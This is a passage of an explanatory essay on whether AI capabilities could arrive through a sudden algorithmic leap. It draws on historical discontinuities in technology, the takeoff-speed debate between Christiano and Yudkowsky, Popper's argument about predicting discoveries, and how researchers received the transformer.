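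If efficiency normally improves threefold a year, a tenfold gain is worth about two years of progress. This gain came from a new way of training and using LLMs, without a new network design. Reasoning made LLMs much better at mathematics but hardly better at creative writing or guessing where a photo was taken. It made essentially no difference on about a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined.

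Reasoning training probably depended on scale too, and might have failed completely on a model as small as GPT-2. The method rewards successful attempts, so the model has to succeed occasionally before it can learn anything. A model that solves a problem once in 100 tries should produce about five successes in 500 attempts, while one that solves it once in a million tries has only a 0.05% chance of producing even one.

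### Do new abilities appear suddenly?

The evidence so far concerns efficiency, which can improve smoothly while particular abilities appear all at once. Jason Wei and colleagues drew attention to this possibility in 2022, defining an emergent ability as one that "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models" (quoted in *Emergence*, 2025). Small models performed no better than chance on certain tasks, while larger ones did much better. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) mentions such tasks as arithmetic with several digits, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian.

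Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the way researchers keep score, as happens with the ten-step task described earlier. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts the objection in mathematical form. If a model at scale $s$ has an underlying score $Z_s$, and a test counts only results above a pass mark $\tau$, the test reports

$$A_s=\mathbb{P}\{Z_s>\tau\}$$

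Suppose the average underlying score rises by 10 points with every tenfold increase in compute, individual scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5, and the pass mark is 50. The pass rate is then 0.003% when the average is 30, 2.3% when it is 40, 50% when it is 50, and 98% when it is 60.

This explains many of the jumps, but probably not all. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes work by Du and colleagues, who compared models by prediction penalty instead of size. On some tasks, models did no better than chance until the penalty fell below a particular value, even when the researchers used a smooth scoring method. RoboJEPA's abrupt success at pushing objects, described earlier, is similar.

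A third explanation, which *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) reports, is that larger models steadily improve at following instructions and using examples in a prompt. An ability may then seem to appear suddenly when the model has really become able to understand what the test requires. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore treats a claim of emergence as stronger if it still holds when the scoring method and prompt change, and if researchers can find a new mechanism inside the larger network.

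Researchers now mostly disagree about which cases of emergence are real, rather than whether any are. Even the real cases don't show that software advances in jumps, because the smaller and larger models usually run the same software, so an ability can appear suddenly without anyone having had a new idea.

### An abrupt idea with a gradual benefit

A single paper introduced the transformer in 2017, but most of the design's benefit came gradually. According to Gundlach's extrapolation, a modern transformer would have been about 77 times as efficient as an LSTM at the compute of 2017's leading runs. By 2023, larger training runs had increased the same design's advantage, leaving out mixture-of-experts, another 22-fold, to about 1,700-fold.

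Whether 2017 counts as a discontinuity depends on the normal rate of progress. In a field that improves by a factor of $r$ each year, a gain of $g$ equals $\log g/\log r$ years of progress. The transformer's gain was 7.9-fold at the small scale where the experiments were most direct. That is two years of progress at the 2.8-fold yearly rate from Ho and colleagues, nearly five at the 1.57-fold rate from the experiment on recipes and data, and about 24 at the 9% yearly rate of scale-independent improvements. The transformer looked like an ordinary step in the older estimates partly because they spread its growing benefit over every year and counted it as the normal rate.

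A similar idea might have a more sudden effect next time. The transformer's benefit grew slowly because companies still had to build the computers needed to exploit it. Forethought imagines that nobody discovered the transformer until 2026. Even a badly made transformer might then have been 100 times better than an LSTM, and researchers could hardly have missed the improvement. Byrnes, who expects a sudden takeoff after a new paradigm, argues from the same record that once people have the right core idea, they get close to its limits fairly quickly.

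## How often do technologies leap, and could AI be an exception?

The move to transformers is a single case, which is too little to show how often technologies leap. AI Impacts spent several years collecting records of other technologies, from pyramids to particle accelerators, and reported the results in *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020).

### How AI Impacts counted leaps

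The researchers began with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, these came from questions on Facebook and Quora, image searches for abrupt-looking graphs, and a public bounty. Discover magazine reported that the bounty paid $50 to $500 for a strong example. The researchers then had to choose a measure for each technology, largely based on what data they could find. For cotton gins, it could be the amount of cotton one worker cleans in a day, the cost of cleaning a dollar's worth, or the number of injuries. They ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas.

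They measured each jump by how many years it would have taken at the earlier rate of progress, minus the years that had passed since the last record. If a record stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, a new machine that reaches 800 makes 100 years of progress in five, so the jump is 95 years. They called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly broke it.

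Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 had a large one. But many of those trends were noisy or had few data points, and only ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust.

| Event | Year | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
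| SS *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power by weight | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
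| YBCO, a ceramic | 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 |

Some of these figures depend heavily on how the researchers drew the earlier trend. British warships had been growing along a hyperbola, a curve that rises toward infinity as it approaches a particular date. The *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve.

### Explosives and superconductors

The usual rating for an explosive is the number of kilograms of TNT needed to do the work of one kilogram of it. Over roughly 1,100 years, chemical explosives went from about 0.5 to about 2, which is two doublings. The first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500, another eleven doublings in one step:

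$$\frac{\log_2(4500/2)}{\log_2(2/0.5)}\times 1100\approx 6{,}100\ \text{years}$$

Katja Grace (2015), in *The Biggest Technological Leaps*, estimated that nuclear weapons were a jump of about 6,000 years of progress in explosives. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* later put it at about 7,000. Both figures assume exponential progress. Extrapolating linearly from the same two ratings would make the jump more than three million years.

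Measured by cost, nuclear weapons may not have been a jump. In 2014 dollars, each early bomb cost about $335 million to make and had the power of 20,000 tons of TNT, or roughly $16,800 a ton. TNT itself cost about $10,500 a ton. Including the cost of the Manhattan Project, spread over the nine bombs built by 1946, raises the nuclear figure to $111,000 a ton. The comparison slightly favors TNT, because its price covers only the explosive, and one plane could deliver a nuclear weapon. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* estimates that by 1950 nuclear attack was about ten times cheaper than firebombing. So cost improved over several years, rather than in a single year as power by weight did.

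Superconductors are materials that carry electricity without resistance when they are cold enough. The first one discovered, mercury, had to be below 4.2 kelvin, about four degrees above absolute zero. The record temperature then rose by an average of 0.41 kelvin a year, and physicists took a 1957 theory to rule out superconductivity much above 30 kelvin. In 1986 a ceramic containing copper and oxygen reached about that limit, which put it 26 years ahead of the trend. The next year a related ceramic, YBCO, passed 90 kelvin. At the old rate, that rise of nearly 60 kelvin would have taken about 140 years.

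AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* puts the rate of increase after YBCO at 5.7 kelvin a year, fourteen times the earlier rate. That pace didn't last, and Argonne National Laboratory's *Superconducting temperature record set at ordinary pressures* reports that a record of 133 kelvin (minus 220 degrees Fahrenheit) stood for more than 30 years. AI Impacts doesn't count these materials among very important technologies, so even a jump equal to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate can have modest consequences.

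### What the leaps had in common

Many of the jumps were in things that nobody much wanted. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the *Great Eastern* as about five times heavier than any earlier ship. The ship never filled its holds and lost money for years. The Paris Gun could throw a shell 25 miles up, but it was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city and was meant to frighten Parisians. Engineers could perhaps have built either one earlier if anyone had seen a reason to.

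Sixteen of the 38 trends tracked a single feature of a product, such as a ship's size, and averaged 4.6 jumps equal to ten or more years of progress. The other 22 averaged 0.7. Six trends came close to measuring how well a product did its main job. They had two such jumps in total, both equal to less than a century of progress. That's a small sample, but it suggests that progress is smoother in whatever people are directly trying to improve.

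Other jumps happened when a technology crossed a threshold. The Wright brothers' 1903 plane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest liners in 1909, but planes couldn't compete for the transatlantic speed record until their range reached about 1,600 miles. By then they had been getting faster for sixteen years, and the first non-stop flight was about four times as fast as the best ship. Neither range nor speed had leaped, so anyone following both could have predicted the jump in the record.

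Sharp changes in the rate of progress also tended to come with jumps. Grace found such changes in 15 trends, and in 14 of them at least one coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a leap in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterward, at least for a while.

The collection includes two trends from AI, and neither jumped ahead by ten years. The rating of the best chess program rose so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out on the graph. AlexNet changed the direction of its field, but it was only a few years ahead of the trend set by earlier image-recognition programs. That trend is close to a guess, however, because the researchers had only two years of earlier results to compare AlexNet with.

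### How common are leaps in general?

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had a large, robust jump. The researchers went looking for jumps and paid people to suggest them, so this rate is far too high for technology in general, and they treat it as a loose upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate survey of 50 technologies, found big jumps in 12 and includes a guess that about four, or 8%, would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. Even 8% may be too high.

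Some biases would instead lead the study to undercount jumps. It covered only part of the history of many trends, so it probably missed some jumps. It also excluded the first appearance of anything, since going from zero to one is infinitely many years of progress. Grace came to think that large jumps were more common than she had believed, though still not that common.

Her figures give two base rates. An average trend had a 0.1% chance of a large, robust jump in any given year, or about 2.5% over 25 years. Such jumps also accounted for 14% of all the progress in an average trend. If human-level AI does arrive at some point, the second figure is more relevant to whether it arrives in a leap. Both figures are too high because of how the cases were selected.

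### Why a worse version usually comes first

Paul Christiano argues in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that leaps should be rare in anything valuable, because a slightly worse version of something is easier to work out how to make, so somebody will probably make it first. If a human-level AI would earn its owner $1 trillion a year, and one a tenth as useful would earn $100 billion, a company that can already build the weaker one has a strong incentive to sell it. When many companies are competing, one of them will, and the stronger AI will then replace something almost as good.

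Competition can also smooth progress by driving up spending. AI Impacts imagines a gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets pass 500 meters a second. Manufacturers would be willing to spend almost a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed might then jump, but buyers would pay so much more that they would get little extra value per dollar. The early cost of nuclear weapons fits this account.

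Christiano turned the argument into an economic forecast. He expects world output to double over some four-year period, growing about 19% a year, before it first doubles in a single year. He still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

When the two men debated this in 2021, Yudkowsky accepted that weaker versions come first but denied that they have to be useful. For example, an hour before the first nuclear pile became self-sustaining, it was almost self-sustaining but supplied no useful power. He thinks chimpanzees show that a system with 95% of the necessary technology might have much less than 10% of the effect. He also objected that regulators might take years to approve a useful early AI while its successors improved.

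This is a fair objection to the idea that every precursor earns money in proportion to its quality. Planes with a range of 1,000 miles could not cross the Atlantic, but they were useful for other things, and people could watch them improve. Christiano's argument is most reliable where people will pay for a half-finished product, and the dispute is largely about whether anyone would pay for half of a new learning algorithm.

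### Byrnes's counterexamples

One objection to a sudden breakthrough in AI is that if a much better kind of AI were possible, someone would already have found it. Byrnes concedes in *Foom & Doom 1* that very profitable technologies rarely get a sudden breakthrough that people could have made many years earlier, but he says it does happen sometimes and gives several examples. How well each example applies to AI depends on how much there was to gain, how many people were working on the problem, and whether a single idea was enough to solve it.

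Wheeled suitcases are the weakest example. Bernard Sadow applied for his American patent in 1970, long after wheels and suitcases were both common. But the potential reward was small compared with AI's, and few people were looking for the idea, partly because porters carried the bags. Sadow's suitcase, which rolled flat on four small wheels and was pulled by a strap, was also worse than the stable upright kind with a long handle, which arrived only in 1987.

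The torpedo bat moves some of a baseball bat's wood from the tip to the place where the player usually hits the ball. The rules had long permitted this shape. It became famous in 2025, when the New York Yankees hit nine home runs in one game, although Aaron Judge hit three of those with an ordinary bat. Few engineers had been working on better bats, even though good hitters earn tens of millions of dollars a year and a better bat would be valuable. The torpedo bat was a single idea, but the gain was so small that analysts argued over whether there was any.

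Bitcoin supports Byrnes's argument much better. Its anonymous inventor published the design in 2008, and it eventually became worth more than a trillion dollars. Most of the design's parts were already at least ten years old, including chains of time-stamped records and puzzles that make a computer prove it has done some work. The new step was to combine them so that strangers could agree on who owned what without a bank, by paying new coins to whoever did the work of keeping the record. No earlier scheme for digital money had anything like a tenth of Bitcoin's later use. Still, the people looking for such a scheme were mainly a small community of cryptography enthusiasts. The benefit also came slowly. More than a year after the launch, bitcoins were still worth so little that a programmer paid 10,000 of them for two pizzas.

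Judea Pearl's work on cause and effect shows that many researchers can miss a useful method, though weaker versions of his already existed. Pearl drew the assumed causes as arrows between variables and gave rules for calculating the effect of changing one variable. Thousands of researchers in medicine and economics could have used such a method, although no company stood to make a fortune from it. Pearl's version was clearer and more general than earlier ones, but the geneticist Sewall Wright had been drawing causal diagrams since the 1920s, and other statisticians had developed a rival framework by the 1970s.

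The Riemann hypothesis was famous and many people were capable of working on it, yet nobody proved it until November 2026, when a mathematician at Anthropic did so with the company's AI, in a form that a computer can check. Mathematicians had earlier found partial results, such as showing by 1989 that at least two-fifths of the numbers in question lie where Riemann said they all do, but that did not amount to two-fifths of a proof. The example is a poor guide to leaps in usefulness, because mathematicians had spent generations working out the hypothesis's consequences before it was proved.

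So none of the five combines a huge commercial prize, a large and well-funded search, and one idea that immediately made a big difference. Nuclear chain reactions, which Byrnes qualifies with "arguably", come closest. He admits they depended on earlier advances in physics, and suggests that AI may likewise depend on some understanding that nobody has yet.

It's also unclear how crowded the relevant part of AI is. Most of the money goes into LLMs, so a good idea that requires abandoning them could be neglected, as Bitcoin was. But Byrnes also writes that people have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to find the cortex's algorithm. If so, that search isn't neglected, and the problem would have to be hard, more like the Riemann hypothesis than the wheeled suitcase.

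The first comment on his essay applies Christiano's argument to the new paradigm. Before anyone has the complete algorithm, researchers will have an inefficient, partial one that they can usefully combine with LLMs. Performance would then follow the old trend or rise faster. Byrnes doubts that a partial version would do anything LLMs don't already do better. Each could be right about a different kind of design. A memory system that fits onto an LLM would have customers immediately, while a learner that has to start from nothing, like AlphaZero, might have none until it was very good.

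### Could AI be an exception?

AI Impacts also reviewed the reasons for expecting AI to progress less smoothly than other technologies. It found none of them compelling, though it considers the question open. Its 2018 page calls the base rate of jumps across all technologies extremely low, but the group had verified only about five jumps by then, fewer than in its final count.

The most relevant reason to think AI could be an exception is that intelligence might depend on one simple algorithm. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things and that large jumps are rare. That's a reasonable starting point, but it groups inventions like the safety pin with discoveries about how nature works. Nuclear weapons and the superconductor YBCO, which were both large jumps, each followed a major surprise in basic science. Grace noticed this and thought it might be a coincidence. By her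 rough count, the twentieth century had about 70 discoveries of that rank, so two jumps would mean that about 3% of them led to one. Many of the 70, such as new facts about distant stars, had no immediate use, so the rate must be higher among discoveries that gave people a new ability, though nobody has calculated it.

A second reason is that a new kind of machine may start out far ahead on some measure. The first airplane was about 40 feet wide, and nobody had to start with microscopic planes and work up to that width. AI Impacts answers that when a measure matters, people have usually been improving it by other means already. For example, an AI that could suddenly run companies would affect profits, which people have pursued for centuries. This is a convincing argument about what to measure, but it doesn't show that profits would rise slowly.

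AI Impacts probably gives too little weight to uneven skills. A self-driving car has to be adequate at every part of driving before it can drive alone, and by then it may be far better than people at noticing cyclists. AI Impacts points out that skills are similarly uneven whenever one kind of machine replaces another, and that people can use the good parts early, as drivers do with navigation software. It grants that this doesn't work for every skill, because a human driver can't use a computer's quick reactions. LLMs are already better than most people at mathematics and programming but can't retain what they learn on the job. If that gap is what keeps them out of many occupations, closing it could make a lot of their existing ability useful at once, much as longer range did for planes.

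Two further reasons to expect a leap in AI are weak. One is that AI might suddenly become valuable when it passes the human level, but there is no single level to pass, because people vary widely and jobs have many parts. The other is that AlphaZero might have been a leap in playing several games with one program, but AI Impacts hadn't checked whether anyone had been trying to do that before. The remaining reason is that AI could speed up its own development. AI Impacts answers that such feedback loops are common and seldom dominate anything. But the average feedback loop is weak evidence about this one, whose strength researchers can try to measure.

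### What a low base rate can settle

The historical record puts the burden of proof on people who expect a leap, but it can't cancel specific evidence about AI. Suppose someone starts with a 10% chance that the decisive advance will come as a leap, a little below Grace's 14% to allow for how the cases were selected. If they judge the evidence from the brain three times as likely in a world where a leap is coming as in one where it isn't, the odds rise from 1:9 to 3:9, or a 25% chance. Someone who thinks that evidence fits both worlds equally well should stay at 10%, and the base rate can't be used to decide which of these judgments is right.

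Measuring leaps in years of progress also understates how much they would matter in a field that moves as fast as AI. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, a leap equal to a century of progress would have to improve them by a factor of $3^{100}$, or about $5\times10^{47}$, far more than computers could need. Byrnes's guess that $10^{21}$ FLOP could train a human-level AI is 500,000 times less than the compute used for Grok 4. At that rate of progress, even a 500,000-fold improvement would equal only 12 years. AI Impacts would class it as a moderate discontinuity, much smaller than the *Great Eastern*'s.

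## Why would the breakthrough be hard to see coming?

People could prepare more easily for a better learning algorithm if they knew roughly what it would be and when to expect it. The philosopher Karl Popper gave a general reason to think they can't know what it would be, and his argument limits what any forecast of a breakthrough can contain.

### Predicting a discovery without making it

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper argued against historicism, the belief that history follows laws that let us predict its course. Marx, for example, thought capitalism would have to give way to socialism. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out Popper's argument in five steps. The first is that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and the second is that no scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow. From these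 Popper concludes that nobody can predict the course of history, that there can be no theory of history comparable to theoretical physics, and that historicism therefore fails.

The breakthrough would be hard to predict because anyone who could fully describe next year's learning algorithm would already have it this year. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre made the same point about concepts. Someone in the Stone Age who predicted the wheel would have to explain what a wheel is, and would invent it by doing so.

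Popper admitted that this was not a proof, but thought he had a proof as well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he held that no scientific predictor, human or otherwise, can predict its own future results. Roughly, a machine that tries to predict what it will conclude next year has to go through the same steps it would go through then, so it can't finish early. A faster machine could predict the conclusion, but only by making the discovery first.

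He also distinguished laws from trends. Astronomers can predict eclipses because the solar system is isolated and repeats itself. A trend lasts only as long as the conditions that produced it. The threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency is a trend, since it depends on money, researchers and a supply of improvements they can find. Extrapolating it doesn't show whether a new paradigm will arrive.

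Genewein and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about AI without citing Popper. They call it "near impossible" to predict true paradigm shifts and their effects, but warn against dismissing such shifts just because they are hard to forecast. They suggest studying the limits of intelligence in ways that would apply to any paradigm. The physical limit on erasing bits, which Carlsmith used in his brain estimate, is an example because it holds for every computer, whatever software it runs.

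Popper's argument proves less than it seems to. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that it is true only by definition. A professor who tells students they won't know the answers to the questions they can't answer hasn't shown that the exam contains any such questions. The article also mentions that some people in the early twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to build one. The philosopher of science Veli Virmajoki gives another example in *Unpredicatibility of the Future of Science. Against the Received Wisdom* (2023). Governments don't know whether fusion power will be commercially useful, but they pay for fusion experiments because they have good reason to think the experiments will settle the question.

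In the same way, a forecaster who has no idea how to solve continual learning can still expect somebody to solve it. Popper himself allowed conditional predictions. The hardware overhang argument is such a prediction: if an algorithm learns as efficiently as a brain, existing data centers could run a great many copies of it.

With a good theory, forecasters can sometimes predict a discovery in detail. Astronomers had known for years that Uranus strayed from its predicted path. In the 1840s two of them independently used Newton's theory of gravity to calculate where an unknown planet would have to be to cause this, and they were right about Neptune. Nobody has a theory of intelligence that can be used to work out how many ideas are missing. It is reasonable to forecast that someone will fill this gap, but it could happen next month or in 2060.

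### Methods that look worse when they are small

Researchers may have the right idea but drop it after a disappointing small-scale test. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute, and Gundlach and colleagues point out that such innovations can look modest in small experiments. They add that some methods might even reduce performance at small scale but improve it at large scale.

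An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the prediction penalty $L$ of an old and a new method depends on training compute $C$ as follows:

$$L_{\text{old}}=10\,C^{-0.05}\qquad L_{\text{new}}=20\,C^{-0.07}$$

The new method starts out worse but improves faster as compute grows. The two methods perform equally well when $C^{0.02}=2$, or $C=2^{50}$, which is about $10^{15}$ FLOP. Setting their penalties equal at different amounts of compute gives the compute-equivalent gain, $g=C^{0.4}/2^{20}$.

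| Compute (FLOP) | Old method's penalty | New method's penalty | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{12}$ | 2.51 | 2.89 | 0.06 |
| $10^{15}$ | 1.78 | 1.78 | about 1 |
| $10^{18}$ | 1.26 | 1.10 | 15 |
| $10^{22}$ | 0.79 | 0.58 | 600 |

A student who tried the new method at $10^{12}$ FLOP would find that the old one did equally well with 6% of the compute. Dropping the new method would be sensible, but the student would miss a 600-fold improvement.

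But a more careful student would test several sizes. Between $10^{12}$ and $10^{14}$ FLOP, the old method's penalty falls by 21% and the new method's by 28%, so the gap shrinks from 0.38 to 0.10. Anyone who plotted those points could see that the lines were about to cross. The student could also reach the crossing quickly in this case, since a gaming card like the RTX 4090 can do $10^{15}$ operations in about 12 seconds at full speed. AI companies routinely test new methods at a range of sizes.

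How much this helps depends on the new method's handicap. If the 20 in the second formula were 30, the lines would not cross until about $7\times10^{23}$ FLOP. That much computation would cost roughly half a million dollars at the 2025 price used earlier for a lifetime of brain computation. At $10^{12}$ FLOP, the new method's penalty would be 73% higher than the old one's, and few people would run a series of experiments on a method that did so badly.

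Slopes are also hard to measure. The OpenAI researchers who recommended the wrong balance of data and network size in 2020 specialized in this kind of measurement. According to Gundlach and colleagues, researchers later traced the error to using small networks, leaving some of the weights out of the count, and keeping a fixed warm-up period at the start of training.

Bad settings can hide a good method too. Adam replaced a simpler training method, and Gundlach's team found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer using that older method with batches of more than 128 examples. Researchers long believed the older method was inherently worse for transformers, but a 2025 study found only a very small difference with the right settings. So when a new method fails a small test, the idea may be bad, or nobody may have learned how to use it yet.

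If the crossing point is high, only someone with a lot of compute can find it. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on computing power would hold back the discovery of new methods as well as their use. A breakthrough of this kind would probably come from a large company, which would know about it before anyone else. Byrnes describes a different kind of breakthrough, an algorithm that would run on very little hardware. A small test should therefore be enough to reveal the finished version, but an unfinished version may show nothing.

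### Parts that do nothing until they are combined

If the cortex's algorithm works only when all its parts are in place, researchers could be close to finding it and still have produced only the toy simulations that Byrnes mentions.

Suppose the algorithm has twelve parts, each undiscovered part has a 10% chance of turning up in any given year, and nothing works until all twelve are known. At the start, the average wait for the complete algorithm is about 30 years. Once researchers have found eleven parts, it is 10 years. Performance stays at zero throughout, so someone who charts it can't tell whether the average remaining wait is 30 years or 10.

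Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that to know human-level AI is decades away, researchers would have to know which advances are still missing and how hard each one will be to make. He thinks they will probably learn this only once they have made them all, so even after the next breakthrough, they still won't know how many more they need.

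A reader of the essay pointed out in a comment that even a perfect forecaster might get no warning. If you roll a 20-sided die until it comes up 1, you should always expect to need 20 more rolls, even just before the roll that succeeds. Similarly, if the last missing idea has a 1-in-20 chance of turning up each year, a forecaster would be right to say "about 20 years" even just before the discovery.

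In practice, though, parts are often useful for something else before anyone combines them, as the transformer's were. Researchers introduced attention, its way of relating words to one another, in a 2014 translation system that used older networks. Its shortcut connections between layers came from image recognition in 2015, and the original form of its normalization step dates from 2016. Each of these improved existing networks immediately, and the papers were free to read, so progress on the parts was visible. But nobody had a list of the parts that a much better language model would need.

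When people know which parts a breakthrough needs, they can track progress on each one. People in 1915 knew that a plane needed more range to cross the Atlantic. For human-level AI, a forecaster could track how much data a system needs to learn a new skill and how much it retains after months of use. These measurements would give some warning if the two abilities improve gradually, but none if both depend on the same missing part.

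### What the Wrights, Rutherford and Fermi expected

Yudkowsky thinks that even the people closest to a discovery usually judge how near it is by whether they can see how to do it themselves, so a technology feels decades away until very shortly before it works. He uses flight and nuclear energy as examples, though the historical record differs slightly from his account of them.

In a 1908 speech in France, Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. The two of them flew in 1903. He had made the prediction after a discouraging summer in which their new glider produced much less lift than published tables had led them to expect. That autumn the brothers built a small, cheap wind tunnel and measured wing shapes for themselves. The measurements helped them build a glider they could control by the end of 1902.

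Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his time, spoke in September 1933 about getting energy from atoms. The Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) reported him saying that experiments had proved such hopes to be "moonshine". In one version of the speech, he limits the claim to the methods and knowledge of the day, while in another he doubts that anyone will ever get commercially useful energy this way.

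When Rutherford dismissed atomic energy, he was talking about firing particles at atoms. He was right that this method wastes energy, because nearly all the particles miss. His mistake, at least in the stronger version of his statement, was to assume that there would be no other method. Yudkowsky describes him as dismissing energy from fission, but fission was unknown until December 1938.

The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in London and took it as a challenge. He later said the answer came to him when a traffic light changed and he crossed the street, although the BBC's *A Point of View* notes that he told the story twice, with different timing. Neutrons carry no electric charge, so they can enter a nucleus easily. If some element gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed, one reaction would lead to two, then four, then eight. Eighty doublings would produce about $10^{24}$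 reactions.

Szilard didn't know of any element that behaved like this. His first candidate was beryllium, which seemed unstable only because the published mass of helium was wrong. He applied for a patent in 1934 and assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. Its main examples, which relied on particles made of several neutrons stuck together, would not have worked. He thought £2,000 would pay for a systematic test of all 92 elements, but he could hardly get any physicist interested. In December 1938, the same month that chemists in Berlin split uranium, he told the Admiralty that the patent was no longer worth keeping.

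Physicists who doubted Szilard's scheme for a nuclear chain reaction in 1934 had good reasons, because an essential part was missing and he had filled the gap with guesses. When the missing part turned up, he understood its importance almost at once because he had already thought through the rest. An AI researcher with most of a new paradigm might look much like Szilard did in 1934, and so would many researchers whose ideas will never work.

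Enrico Fermi's case is weaker evidence than the essay suggests. Yudkowsky says that in 1939, three years before building the first nuclear reactor, Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction. The figure seems to come from Szilard's recollections, in which Fermi calls a chain reaction a "remote possibility" and tells the physicist Isidor Rabi that he means ten percent. Nobody had yet shown that splitting uranium released extra neutrons, though experiments, including some of Fermi's own, did so within weeks. A 10% estimate isn't a blunder just because the event happened. Yudkowsky also believes Fermi later said useful nuclear power was fifty years away, but admits he didn't keep the citation.

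All these cases are famous because they are surprising, which makes them a biased sample. Suppose "fifty years" means a 2% chance each year. The chance of success within two years is then about 4%, so out of a hundred reasonable forecasts, about four would look ridiculous two years later, and people would quote those four. Experts have also expected progress too soon. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

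Yudkowsky accepts that many people who said "decades" were right. That doesn't refute his narrower claim that an expert who can't see how to build something will say much the same whether it is two years away or fifty. Such a forecast is therefore weak evidence that the thing is far off, and no evidence that it is near.

### Why no sign may settle the matter

Yudkowsky tested his view at a conference where a panel of well-known AI researchers had agreed that human-level AI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One answer was a robot that could put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any. The other was a score of 80% to 90% on Winograd schemas, short sentences that require common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. The best systems at the time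 scored 50% to 60%.

Within months, a paper reported about 70%. The panelist's two-year forecast seems to have held, but with very little time to spare, as language models reached about 90% in 2019. The forecast also addressed a much narrower question than when machines will match people.

The essay's title refers to a psychology experiment from 1968, in which smoke seeped into a room where students were filling out forms. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky infers that fire alarms are useful mainly because they make it socially safe to leave. He expects no AI result to have that effect, because people can always conclude that the task was easier than they had thought, as many did when a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997.

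He was partly wrong about the social side. Genewein and colleagues describe human-level AI as a concrete goal for the next decade at many of the largest AI organizations, so researchers can now discuss it without embarrassment. But this change came from the success of LLMs, and it doesn't help anyone judge whether a different algorithm is close. It may make that harder, because each new LLM result draws attention away from other approaches.

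### How researchers received the transformer

The transformer is the best recent test of whether experts recognize a major idea when they see it. Eight researchers, most of them at Google, introduced it in June 2017 in *Attention Is All You Need*, a paper mainly about translation. After three and a half days of training on eight GPUs, the new design scored 28.4 on a standard English-to-German test, more than two points above the previous best. The paper's conclusion mentioned plans to try it on images, audio and video.

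According to a 2024 Wired article, one reviewer was extremely positive about the paper, one was positive, and one thought it was OK. The conference accepted it for a poster session, where it drew a crowd. So specialists liked the design from the start, but mostly as a faster and better way to translate. That was a fair reading of the results, because much of the design's advantage appeared only when companies trained far larger models.

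The timing would also have been hard to guess. Genewein and colleagues expect paradigm shifts when the existing method reaches its ceiling. But Google had begun moving its translation service to an LSTM system only in late 2016, and the improvement was large enough to make headlines. Although researchers knew that LSTMs made poor use of parallel chips, progress had not stalled. One case can't refute a general expectation, but this one suggests that waiting for LLMs to stall would be a poor way to get early warning.

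Researchers recognized the transformer's importance fairly quickly after that. OpenAI released its first GPT model in June 2018, and Google released BERT, another transformer trained on large amounts of text, that October. By the end of 2018, a careful reader of the research could have seen that the design was taking over, four years before ChatGPT made it famous. This is a good reason to expect some warning before a new paradigm arrives. But if the new idea didn't need bigger computers, there might be much less time between the warning and the effect.

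### False alarms

Researchers often announce replacements for the transformer, and most lead nowhere. One of these, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, attracted unusual attention. Sapient Intelligence, a company in Singapore, released it in June 2025. It had only 27 million weights, tens of thousands of times fewer than a leading LLM. Its design imitated the brain, with a slow module for planning and a fast one for details, and it was not trained on any text. Its developers reported a score of 40.3% on the first set of ARC puzzles, compared with 34.5% for o3-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models.

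The ARC Prize team, which runs the test, checked the model on its hidden puzzles. The model scored 32%, still impressive for such a small network, but only 2% on a harder second set. The team then changed one part of the system at a time to find out where the performance came from. When it replaced the two brain-like modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size, the score came within about five percentage points of the original.

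Most of the benefit came from other parts of the system. The model repeatedly reviewed and corrected its own answer, as it had been trained to do. It had also practiced on many rotated and recolored copies of the worked examples that come with each test puzzle. It kept most of its score when the team trained it on those examples alone, which suggests that it was largely learning those particular puzzles rather than a general skill.

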